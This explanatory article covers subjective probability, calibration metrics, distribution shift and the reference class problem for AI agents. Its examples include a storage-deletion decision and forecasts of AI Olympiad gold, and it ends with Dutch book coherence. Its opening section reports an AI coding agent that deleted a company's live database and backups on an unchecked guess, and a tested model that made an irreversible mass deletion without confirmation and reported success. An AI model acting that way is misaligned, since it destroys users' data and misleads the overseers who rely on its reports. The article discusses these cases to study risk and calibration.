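# Subjective probability and calibrated uncertainty for AI agents in novel situations

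## Probability, calibration and what makes a situation novel

Subjective probability treats probability as a degree of belief. An agent's *credence* in a claim is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly the agent expects the claim to be true. The theory was developed with people in mind, but it now also matters for language model agents, which are language models that act over several steps with tools and observe the results. These agents have to book, edit, pay and delete without knowing for certain what will happen. They can often rely on the outcomes of many similar cases. In a *novel situation*, an agent lacks an adequate record of comparable cases with known outcomes, but it still has to act on some credence.

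Suppose an agent is about to irreversibly delete a storage volume, the rented disk on which a company keeps its data. A wrong deletion means a loss of 100, stopping to ask a human means a loss of 5, and the human always catches a mistake. If *p* is the probability that the deletion is wrong, the average loss from acting is 100*p*, so the agent should ask whenever *p* exceeds 5%. If the agent estimates *p* at 2%, it expects a loss of 2 from acting and goes ahead. But if 20% of such deletions in fact go wrong, the average loss from acting is 20, four times the loss from asking. The agent's rule is sound, and the mistake comes entirely from its estimate of *p*.

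The threshold for asking a human depends on the stakes. A human who misses one mistake in five removes only 80 of the 100 at risk, so asking is worthwhile only when the probability of error is above 5/80, or 6.25%. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this rule to several possible responses, such as acting, verifying, trying the action in a sandbox or asking for approval. For each response, the agent multiplies the remaining probability of failure by the consequence and adds the burden of the response itself, then chooses the response with the smallest total. Two actions with the same 20% chance of error can therefore deserve different treatment, because an agent can repeat a failed search but cannot recall a bank transfer. In the paper's simulation, a rule based only on the probability of failure left serious side effects in 14.75% of runs, compared with 7.02% for CASEL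 using the same amount of computing. The simulation assumes how well each intervention works, so these figures rank the rules but don't predict how they would perform in actual use.

Real agents do run commands of this sort on a guess. Jacobs describes one case from April 2026 in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, with one call to the company's cloud provider. The model later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy kept for testing, and had not checked, though a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence about what it computed beforehand. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that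 the company later got its data back, but the agent had no grounds for counting on that. *AgentAbstain* (2026) documents a similar case in testing, in which a model carried out an irreversible mass deletion without asking anyone to confirm and reported success.

Part of the trouble is how developers score agents. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that a benchmark which compares only the final state of a database gives the same mark to an agent that guessed a record's identifier and to one that looked it up. Under such scoring, an agent loses something by asking a question and gets no credit for any disaster the question prevents. Better probability estimates would not fix that incentive, but an agent with the right incentive would still need them.

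### Credences and evidence

An agent's credences can be inconsistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the usual requirements for a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. No credence is negative, the credences in the possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. These requirements are the finite form of the probability axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* traces the standard version of the axioms to a 1933 monograph by the mathematician A. N. Kolmogorov. An agent that gives 2% to "the deletion is wrong" and 90% to "the deletion is fine" violates these requirements, because the two credences must sum to 100%.

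Learning enters through *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing on the supposition of another:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}, \quad P(B) > 0.$$

Writing the numerator as $P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ gives Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

Suppose the deletion is wrong exactly when the live system also uses the volume, and that the agent begins with a credence of 2% in that. Before deleting, it reads the log and finds that something wrote to the volume a minute ago. Say that 90% of live volumes show such recent activity, and 10% of unused ones. Out of 1,000 volumes, 20 are live and 18 of those show activity; 980 are unused and 98 of those show it. So activity appears on 116 volumes, of which 18 are live:

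$$P(\text{live} \mid \text{activity}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.018}{0.116} \approx 0.155.$$

The credence has risen from 2% to 15.5%, which is above the 5% threshold, so the agent should now ask. In the procedure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the agent sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor, so the ratio of 18 to 98 stays the same.

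The 2% prior comes from outside Bayes' rule. An agent that started at 20% would end at 69% on the same log entry, and the probability axioms permit both starting points. They also permit an agent not to learn from experience in the ordinary way. If an agent has seen a hundred ravens, all black, its earlier credences still determine whether it now considers the next raven more likely to be black. An agent can therefore be perfectly consistent and very inaccurate, so forecasters also compare their numbers with outcomes.

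### Scoring a set of forecasts

One outcome is very weak evidence about whether a forecast of 2% was good, so we have to compare many forecasts with their outcomes. A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen. Below are ten deletions and the probabilities of failure that three imaginary agents gave to each.

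| Deletion | Failed? | Moderate agent | Constant agent | Extreme agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | no | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | yes | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | no | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | no | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| 6 | yes | 80% | 50% | 98% |
| 7 | yes | 80% | 50% | 98% |
| 8 | no | 80% | 50% | 98% |
| 9 | yes | 80% | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | yes | 80% | 50% | 98% |

The moderate agent gave five deletions a 20% chance of failing, and one of them failed. It gave the other five an 80% chance, and four failed, so it is calibrated on this record. The constant agent is also calibrated, because it gave every deletion a 50% chance of failing, which was the overall failure rate. The extreme agent is not calibrated, because 20% of the deletions it gave a 2% chance of failing did fail, as did 80% of those it gave a 98% chance.

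*Expected calibration error* is calculated by grouping forecasts of similar confidence, finding the gap between average stated probability and observed frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The *Brier score* doesn't require groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. A forecaster expects its best Brier score when it reports what it really believes. *Sharpness* is how far the forecasts move from the overall average towards 0 or 1, measured here as the mean distance from 50%.

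| | Moderate agent | Constant agent | Extreme agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness | 0.30 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.192 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are useless for deciding which deletions to make because it gives every deletion the same probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that always stating the average rate is calibrated but doesn't show which cases are riskier. The Brier score reflects this difference. The statistician Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it equals the miscalibration, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones, plus a term fixed by the overall rate. The score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 for the moderate agent, 0 − 0 + 0.25 for the constant agent, and about 0.032 − 0.09 +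 0.25 for the extreme agent.

However, a better Brier score does not always mean better decisions, because the loss from an error in a probability depends on whether the error moves the agent across the threshold between asking and acting. At the original stakes (a loss of 100 for a failure and 5 for a question), the moderate and constant agents both ask about all ten deletions and lose 50. The extreme agent has a better Brier score than the constant agent, but it acts on the first five deletions, has one failure, asks about the other five, and loses 125. If the loss for a question is 30 instead, the moderate agent acts on the five safer deletions and loses 250, while the constant agent still asks every time and loses 300.

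Ten forecasts are also far too few to show that an agent is poorly calibrated. Even if the extreme agent's 2% were exactly right, at least one failure in five deletions would still occur about 10% of the time. Expected calibration error also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. If all ten of the extreme agent's forecasts go into one group, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 50%, so the error is zero. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of groups can change which method scores better.

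They also warn that calibrated confidence at each step of a task does not guarantee a calibrated forecast for the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if a single fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% at each step is calibrated, but multiplying the two gives 25% for the task, whose true chance is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

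A weaker requirement than calibration is that confidence should rank successes above failures. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received more confidence than a randomly chosen failure; random guessing scores 0.5. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) tested two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, on simulated customer service tasks. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. Remapping the confidence values cannot make forecasts at the bottom of that range useful, because their order barely separates successes from failures.

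### Three kinds of novelty

All these measures need past cases. A new case's *reference class* is the set of past cases in which an outcome's frequency serves as its probability in the new case. The deletion belongs to many reference classes, including all the agent's past deletions, deletions in a staging environment, and deletions through this provider's interface. Their failure rates differ, and philosophers call the choice among them the reference class problem. The number of past cases needed depends on the decision. To rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 90% confidence, an agent needs 45 comparable deletions in a row without a failure, since 0.95 to the power of 45 is just under 0.1.

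A situation can fall short of this in three ways, and each can turn a well-earned 2% into the 20% of the opening example.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the cases a system was fitted or tested on and those it now handles. The possible outcomes are familiar but the inputs are new. Calibration is an average over a mixture of cases, so a change in the mixture alone can break it. Suppose simple deletions fail 1% of the time and tangled ones 21%, and the agent cannot tell them apart. In testing, 95% of deletions are simple and the overall failure rate is 2%, so an agent that always estimates a 2% chance of failure is calibrated. If it moves to a company where 95% are tangled, the failure rate rises to 20%, but the agent still estimates 2%.

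Experiments support this, though unevenly. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which calibration worsened under shift even where accuracy was partly maintained, and in which larger models tended to do better. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, trained a predictor on the runs of some coding agents and applied it to an agent left out of the training. Performance did not collapse overall, but two errors persisted, of about 0.14 in the predicted successes of GPT-5-mini and 0.11 in the predicted failures of Claude Opus 4.6. A user who saw only the average would have missed both. The worst result here comes from *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), which reports that on much harder biomedical questions even the ranking by confidence fell to an AUROC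 of about 0.5.

Recalibration helps if outcomes from the new setting are available. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a result that as few as 50 labelled examples can recover most of the lost calibration, but an agent facing its first irreversible command at a new company does not have that many. Formal guarantees have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the average harm of actions run without a check, but it holds only if the past records are independent draws from the distribution of actions the agent will meet in use.

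The harder case is one with **no comparable record**. The question is clear and its answer will be yes or no, but there is no past frequency to consult, as with an unproved theorem or the first migration of a one-off system. The agent's own forecasting history is an unreliable reference class here, because good calibration overall can hide poor calibration on unusual cases. If an agent has given each of 1,000 deletions a 2% chance of failing, and 20 failed, its overall record is perfectly calibrated. But suppose 980 of the deletions were routine and 16 of those failed. The remaining 20, each unlike anything before it, then account for four failures, a rate of 20%. Applying the 2% to the next unusual deletion assumes that it resembles the routine ones in the ways that affect failure, and the calibration record contains no evidence for that.

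**An unrepresented possibility** is one the agent has not thought of. The axioms assume a complete list of possibilities, and Bayes' rule only redistributes credence among the items on it; a possibility with a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Jacobs reports that at PocketOS the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, so one call destroyed both. An agent that adds a 1% chance of naming the wrong volume to a 1% chance of a faulty script gets 2%, even if there is an 18% chance of something it never listed. A good record elsewhere shows that the agent's lists were complete enough for those cases, but this list may still be missing something.

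The obvious repair is to add a *catch-all hypothesis* that none of the listed explanations is true. But Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis, and it is hard to say how likely a log entry is given "something else". Many philosophers conclude that the orthodox theory cannot handle an agent that becomes aware of new possibilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson disagrees, arguing that becoming aware means learning to draw finer distinctions and that the orthodox theory can describe this well. If that is right, the agent can stay consistent once it has noticed a new possibility, but it still has to choose a probability for the catch-all before then.

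An agent may have some guidance even about contingencies it is unaware of. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that an agent can't control which contingencies it is aware of, but apparently learns to recognise the situations in which it is more likely to be missing some. An agent that has several times found undocumented connections in one provider's systems has reason to reserve some credence for another one there, even without knowing what it will be. At the stakes of the opening example, a further 4% on top of the 2% is enough to make the agent ask.

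## Five interpretations applied to one forecast: would an AI win Olympiad gold by 2025?

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their AI models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. No AI system had done this three years earlier, so forecasters then had a clear question but no comparable record to base a probability on. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) had given the outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. They made their forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell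 us about AI timelines?* explains that the forecasters worked in teams, competed for prizes for good written reasons, and made their last changes on 31 October 2022.

The gap between 2.3% and 8.6% could change a decision. Suppose a company stood to lose 100 if an AI reached gold by 2025 and could insure against this for 5. The threshold is 5%, as with the deletion in the opening example, so the company would have bought the policy if it used the experts' 8.6% but not if it used the superforecasters' 2.3%.

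Before interpreting either number, we need to know which event it is about. The Forecasting Research Institute charts the answers as forecasts of the year in which an AI would win gold, which suggests that people gave a spread of dates and that the 2.3% is the part that fell early enough. Another forecasting question, Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), covers only open-source systems, so a company's private model would not count. OpenAI's model was experimental. According to the company's announcement in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, it worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet.

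### Symmetry, frequency and physical chance

The oldest of the five interpretations is the **classical** one, developed mainly by Pierre-Simon Laplace. It defines an event's probability as the number of cases in which the event happens divided by the total number of cases, provided that all cases are equally possible. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, imagines a casino game with an eight-sided and a twenty-sided die. The gambler ignores the croupier and the table, counts 160 combinations of faces, and gives each a probability of 1/160. This works because casinos make their dice symmetrical and nobody can usefully predict a throw. Even in a casino, though, the symmetry depends partly on what the gambler knows. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the equal odds did. The classical method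 can't be applied to the Olympiad forecast because nobody can identify a set of equally possible ways for AI research to go.

On the **frequency** interpretation, which Richard von Mises developed most fully, a probability is how often an outcome occurs in a long series of similar cases (strictly, the limit of that frequency as the series continues for ever). An agent picks a class of cases and counts. Höltgen's example is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because that was the rate among women with the same genetic mutation. In October 2022 no AI had won gold at any past Olympiad, so the observed frequency was zero whichever class of Olympiads the agent picked. An agent that used zero as its credence would accept a bet against gold at any odds. Von Mises would have refused to give the single event a probability.

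Karl Popper proposed the **propensity** interpretation in the 1950s to give single events probabilities. A propensity is a set-up's physical tendency to produce an outcome, such as a loaded die's tendency to fall on one side. The 2.3% would then describe the state of AI research in October 2022, including its laboratories, chips and ideas. An agent could measure the tendency by running the set-up many times or calculate it from a physical theory, but nobody can rerun 2022 and no theory covers it. It's also unclear how much of the world belongs to the set-up. If it includes every detail and the laws of nature are deterministic, the propensity was either 0 or 1.

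David Lewis's **Principal Principle** of 1980 connects physical chances to credences. If *C* is a reasonable agent's initial credence function, then

$$C(A \mid \text{the chance of } A \text{ is } x, \text{ and } E) = x,$$

where *E* is any evidence that bears on *A* only through its chance. An agent that knows a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should have a credence of 50% in heads, even if the last five tosses were tails. An agent that doesn't know the chance should average over the chances it considers possible. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had a credence of 10% that AI research had a 20% chance of producing a gold medal by 2025, and of 90% that the chance was only 0.3%. The average is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or about 2.3%. So the superforecasters' number need not mean that they thought the chance was 2.3%. But Lewis's principle doesn't help an agent choose the 10%, the 20% or the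 0.3%.

### Support from the evidence

On the **logical** interpretation, which John Maynard Keynes set out in 1921 and Rudolf Carnap developed from the 1940s, a probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. Everything known in October 2022 would support the claim that an AI would win gold by 2025 to some definite degree, even if nobody had worked out what it was. The usual way to work it out starts with the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probabilities if the evidence provides no reason to favour one over another.

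But the answer depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "gold by 2025" and "no gold by 2025" gives 50%. Dividing by the year of the first gold (2023, 2024, 2025, or later if at all) gives 75%. Dividing by the best medal an AI would have won by then (none, bronze, silver or gold) gives 25%. Keynes tried to limit the principle to possibilities that can't be split further into others of the same kind. That works for the faces of a die, but the possible futures of a research field can always be split further.

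Ray Solomonoff found a more principled division in the 1960s. Write the history of the contest as a string of digits, 0 for each year without an AI gold and 1 for each year with one. Then choose a universal computer *U*, one that can run any program, and give each string *x* the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over the (shortest) programs whose output begins with *x*, and |*p*| is the length of a program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple patterns count for more than complicated ones. The probability that the next digit is 1 is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*). Nobody has to choose the possibilities by hand, because every computable pattern is already in the sum.

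If a computable probability law generates the digits, and the shortest program for that law has *K* bits, then the expected squared differences between Solomonoff's predictions and the true probabilities add up to at most *K* ln 2/2 over the infinite sequence, so the predictions must eventually become very good. However, program lengths depend on the choice of computer. A translator of *c* bits lets one computer run another's programs, so switching computers changes any weight in Solomonoff's prior by a factor of at most 2 to the power of *c*. Over a long enough sequence the evidence outweighs that factor, but the choice of computer can determine a single forecast.

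For example, suppose that only two programs fit the record so far, one that prints 0 forever and one that prints a 1 within the next three contests. If the second is five bits longer on the chosen computer, it has 1/32 of the weight of the first, and the probability of gold is 1/33, or 3%. On a computer where it is five bits shorter, a ten-bit change in relative length, the probability is 32/33, or 97%. No program can compute *M* exactly, so a real agent would also have to choose how to approximate it.

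### Degrees of belief

The **subjective** interpretation, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, defines a probability as an agent's own credence, so a question need not have one correct probability. One way to measure a credence is to ask for the price at which the agent would buy or sell a bet. A forecaster with a credence of 2.3% would pay up to 2.3 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an AI won gold by 2025. This interpretation is the most natural reading of the superforecasters' figure, though a group figure summarises many people's credences and may not match any one of them.

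Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI alignment researchers, gave credences of this kind to nearly the same event. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* defines the event as an AI built before the contest being able to win gold under time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano at first thought mainly about how hard the hardest problems would be for a machine. He raised his number after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold and machines would have four chances at an easy set.

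They also worked out how much the result should change someone's relative trust in them. If an AI won gold, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, since 16% is twice 8%. If none did, trust in Christiano relative to Yudkowsky should rise by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. This is Bayes' rule with the two forecasters as the hypotheses. Christiano soon accepted that it was unreasonable to recommend the doubling, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

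Betting prices are an imperfect measure of credence because a price can stay wrong for a long time if traders don't think correcting it is worth tying up their money. A trader on the same page bet a market on the question down from 58% to 40% and considered this a bargain, but complained that the stake would be locked up for years.

The larger difficulty is that subjective probability theory permits 2.3%, 8%, 16% and 43%. Its only firm requirement is *coherence*, or consistency with the probability axioms. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to meet even that requirement. Hadshar reports that in a survey afterwards, the superforecasters' median probability for a year of more than 15% economic growth was 3% by 2100 and 3.8% by 2070. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2070 can't be higher. If every forecaster had been consistent, the medians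 would have been too. But an agent could have fixed this inconsistency by changing either number, without learning anything about economic growth.

### Which past contests count?

The observed frequency of zero is plainly too low. Laplace's *rule of succession* is the standard correction. Assume that each contest has the same unknown chance *r* of producing an AI gold, that the contests are independent once *r* is fixed, and that before any evidence every value of *r* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then

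$$\int_0^1 (1-r)^n \, dr = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

By the same calculation, the probability of *n* + *k* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that *k* more failures follow the *n* already seen, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+k+1} = \frac{k}{n+k+1}.$$

Three contests remained between the end of October 2022 and the end of 2025, so *k* = 3. According to a short history that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the Olympiad has been held every year since 1959 except 1980, which makes 63 contests through 2022. But an agent might instead start counting from the IMO Grand Challenge, a call from about 2019 to build a gold-winning AI, since few people had been trying before then.

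| Past contests counted | Failures | Probability of gold in 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 1959 | 63 | 3/67 = 4.5% |
| Since 1992 | 31 | 3/35 = 8.6% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 3 | 3/7 = 43% |
| None | 0 | 3/4 = 75% |

These rows illustrate the reference class problem. The company would go uninsured if it used the probability in the first row, but would insure if it used any of the others. Starting the count in 1992 happens to reproduce the domain experts' 8.6%, but there is no particular reason to start in that year. An agent would need about 126 failures to get down to the superforecasters' 2.3%, twice as many Olympiads as there had been.

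Each row is open to objection. Nobody entered an AI in most of the 63 contests, so it is somewhat misleading to count them as failures. The class of three has so little data that its result comes mostly from the assumption that all values of *r* were equally likely, which brings back the principle of indifference. If the agent instead treats each block of three contests as a single trial and spreads its credence evenly over the chance per block, the last row falls from 75% to 50% and the one above it from 43% to 33%.

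The rule also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. De Finetti proved that this amounts to assuming an unknown fixed chance, as Laplace did. With AI the order matters a great deal, since a failure in 2022 is stronger evidence about 2023 than a failure in 1975 is. An agent that knows this has a good reason to abandon the rule, but it then needs another model of how fast the chance is rising.

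Hans Reichenbach, another frequentist, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. That is sensible for medical risks. For the Olympiad forecast, the narrow classes have almost no members and the wide ones contain contests that hardly resemble the one being forecast, so his advice doesn't determine which class to use.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every interpretation of probability, not only frequentism, faces this problem in some form. The classical interpretation needs a set of equally possible cases, and the event belongs to many such sets. The logical interpretation requires choosing a statement of the evidence and a language to express it in. A propensity belongs to a type of set-up, and the research of 2022 was an instance of many types. A subjectivist who accepts any coherent credence avoids the problem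 but gives no advice about which credence to have. A subjectivist who adds that credences should follow known frequencies or chances must still specify which frequencies or chances to use.

Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On this view, there is no unconditional probability that an AI wins gold. There is one probability given that we regard the next contest as part of the series since 1959, and another given that we regard it as one of the contests since the Grand Challenge. That seems right as a description of the table, but the company still has to choose one row to act on. Höltgen adds that even the condition doesn't determine the number. Hájek's example was the probability that John Smith lives to 61, given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50, and two mortality tables can give different answers for exactly that class.

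### Probability as the output of a method

Höltgen himself proposes that every probability is the output of a *prediction method*. The agent first chooses an abstraction *x* of the situation, which keeps some features and ignores the rest. It then chooses a predictor, a function *p*(*x*, *A*) that returns a number for the event *A*. For example, a weather service measures temperature and pressure and runs a computer model on them, while the gambler keeps only the symmetry of the dice and uses combinatorics.

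Each row of the table also describes a prediction method, and people applied different ones to the Olympiad. One commenter on Christiano's post, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, divided the exam by type of problem. The commenter expected a geometry program to score 14 points, and gold would then require solving the easiest combinatorics problem and one problem in algebra or number theory. The commenter thought a specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points on the 2015 exam without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

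The forum comment *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* extrapolates a trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, without considering the Olympiad problems themselves. It starts from 20 minutes for OpenAI's model o3 and assumes nine more months of progress, with the length doubling every three months. This gives 160 minutes, well above the average of 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem. Doubling every four months would give 95 minutes, only just above that average. The comment appeared after the event and relies on a model from 2025, so nobody could have used this calculation in 2022.

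If the numbers are constructed this way, we need some reason to act on them. Höltgen finds it in a broad form of calibration, where the forecasts for a set of events are calibrated if they add up to the number of those events that happen. His example is a person deciding each day whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 1, getting wet without it is a loss of 3, and the other two outcomes have no loss. If the forecast for rain is *p*, carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and leaving it at home has an expected loss of 3*p*, so the person should carry it whenever *p* is above 25%.

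Suppose ten days have a 10% forecast of rain and ten have a 60% forecast, and it rains on one of the first ten and six of the second ten. The forecasts are calibrated in both groups. The table gives the actual total utility of three policies.

| Policy | Ten days at 10% | Ten days at 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it above 25% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Always carry it | −9 | −4 | −13 |
| Never carry it | −3 | −18 | −21 |

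The person could have calculated all three totals in advance. For the first policy, the expected utility is 10 × (−0.3) + 10 × (−0.4), which is −7. Höltgen proves that this holds generally. Let $y_i$ be 1 if event *i* happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u_i(1)$ and $u_i(0)$ be the utilities of the two outcomes. Suppose that, for each level of utility, the forecasts are calibrated on the set of events that would bring that utility by happening, and also on the set that would bring it by not happening. Then

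$$\sum_i \big[y_i u_i(1) + (1-y_i)u_i(0)\big] = \sum_i \big[p_i u_i(1) + (1-p_i)u_i(0)\big].$$

The left side is the utility the agent actually receives, and the right side is the utility it expected. The proof works because the total depends only on how many outcomes of each value occur, and calibration gets those counts right. The person therefore doesn't have to know which days will be wet. If the condition holds for each of two policies, the one with the higher expected total also has the higher actual total.

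This result is useful because it explains what forecasts are good for without assuming any true chances in the world. It doesn't guarantee a good total, though. A forecaster who said 35% every day would be calibrated, like the constant agent in the deletion example, and the person would carry the umbrella every day and correctly expect a total of −13. Comparing a few sensible policies is much easier than comparing all of them. Twenty days allow over a million combinations of carrying and leaving the umbrella, and Höltgen points out that forecasts calibrated for every combination would have to be perfect.

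The company deciding about its insurance faces only one event at these stakes. For a single event, the calibration condition requires *p* to equal *y*, so the forecast has to be exactly 0 or 1. The superforecasters' 2.3% fails whatever happens, and so does every other number in this section. At a probability of 2.3%, the uninsured company's expected loss was 2.3, but it could lose only 0 or 100.

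Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when an agent makes only a few grave decisions. He suggests judging the policy behind a decision rather than the single decision. He also suggests that an agent with a few high-stakes choices may reasonably be more averse to risk, and that good calibration in the past gives some reason, however small, to trust the next forecast. He supports this last point by bounding how often a sample of past forecasts could mislead. If forecasts are off by 0.2 on average in a whole population, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 would show an average error below 0.05.

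That bound helps only if the new forecast comes from the same population as the old ones. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar warned that there was little evidence of the same skill on technical subjects such as AI, or on events unlike earlier ones. So the company still has to choose a reference class, now of forecasts instead of Olympiads. Höltgen denies that this is a real problem, because different methods are calibrated on different sets of events and an agent can choose the method that suits the events it cares about. This is a good answer for rain, where years of records show which methods work, but in 2022 no such record existed for AI and hard mathematics. Höltgen equates this lack of a trusted prediction method with Knightian uncertainty, the kind that the economist Frank Knight thought could not be measured.

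### After the gold medal

The result favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Someone who had trusted both equally would now be about 79% confident in the experts' forecast, if those are the only two options. But when forecasts are scored on a single event that happened, whoever gave the highest probability always scores best, even if they give 99% to everything. Events with a true probability of 2.3% also happen about once in 43 times.

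Three more results from the same tournament make bad luck a less comfortable explanation. Language models scored far higher than forecasters had expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute gives these probabilities for what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
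|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The four results are closer to one surprise about the speed of AI progress than to four separate ones, because faster progress in language models would make all four more likely. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 3 in 100,000, which would be overwhelming evidence that something was wrong with them, but multiplication is valid only for independent events. Suppose a superforecaster had a credence of 5% in fast progress and thought that, if it happened, gold had a 40% chance, MATH and MMLU 90% each and QuALITY 95%, independently of one another. The probability of all four happening would then be at least 1.5%, about 500 times the product. With suitable credences for slower progress, this forecaster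 could still have reported exactly the numbers in the table. The axioms allow any joint probability from 0 to 2.3%, the smallest of the four forecasts.

The choice of outcomes also makes the forecasters look worse. Three of the four rows describe the score that models reached, so all three events happened, but a careful forecaster would have spread its probability over many possible scores. By contrast, the same people overestimated progress on other technologies. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, while the actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

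Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that always predicts no change. The institute explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. For the Olympiad question, predicting no change meant predicting that an AI would not win gold. An agent that chose its method by overall accuracy on these questions could therefore have picked one that was wrong about the most novel question.

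## Betting against fifteen language models: coherence as a test that needs no outcomes

The forecasters of 2022 had to wait three years to learn how good their Olympiad forecasts were. Anyone could have checked those forecasts for coherence the same day, because coherence depends only on whether an agent's credences are consistent with one another. The traditional check treats the credences as betting prices and looks for a set of bets that would make a profit whatever happens.

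### Credences as prices

The subjective interpretation measures credences by betting prices, an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey (1926) and Bruno de Finetti (1937). In a survey of betting arguments, Hájek at first assumes that an agent is equally willing to buy or sell a $1 ticket at its price. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at the agent's own prices that loses the agent money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a Dutch book can be made against an agent who violates the probability axioms, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show.

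The agent that gives 2% to "the deletion is wrong" and 90% to "the deletion is fine" would sell a trader a ticket on each claim for a total of 92 cents. Each ticket pays $1 if its claim is true. Exactly one will pay, so the trader makes 8 cents. If the two credences added up to 108%, the trader would sell the agent both tickets instead.

De Finetti's theorem generalises this to any finite list of events. Let $p_i$ be the agent's credence in event *i*. List the finest outcomes that the events distinguish, and let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A trader who buys $b_i$ tickets on each event (a negative number means selling) makes a profit in outcome *j* of

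$$\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

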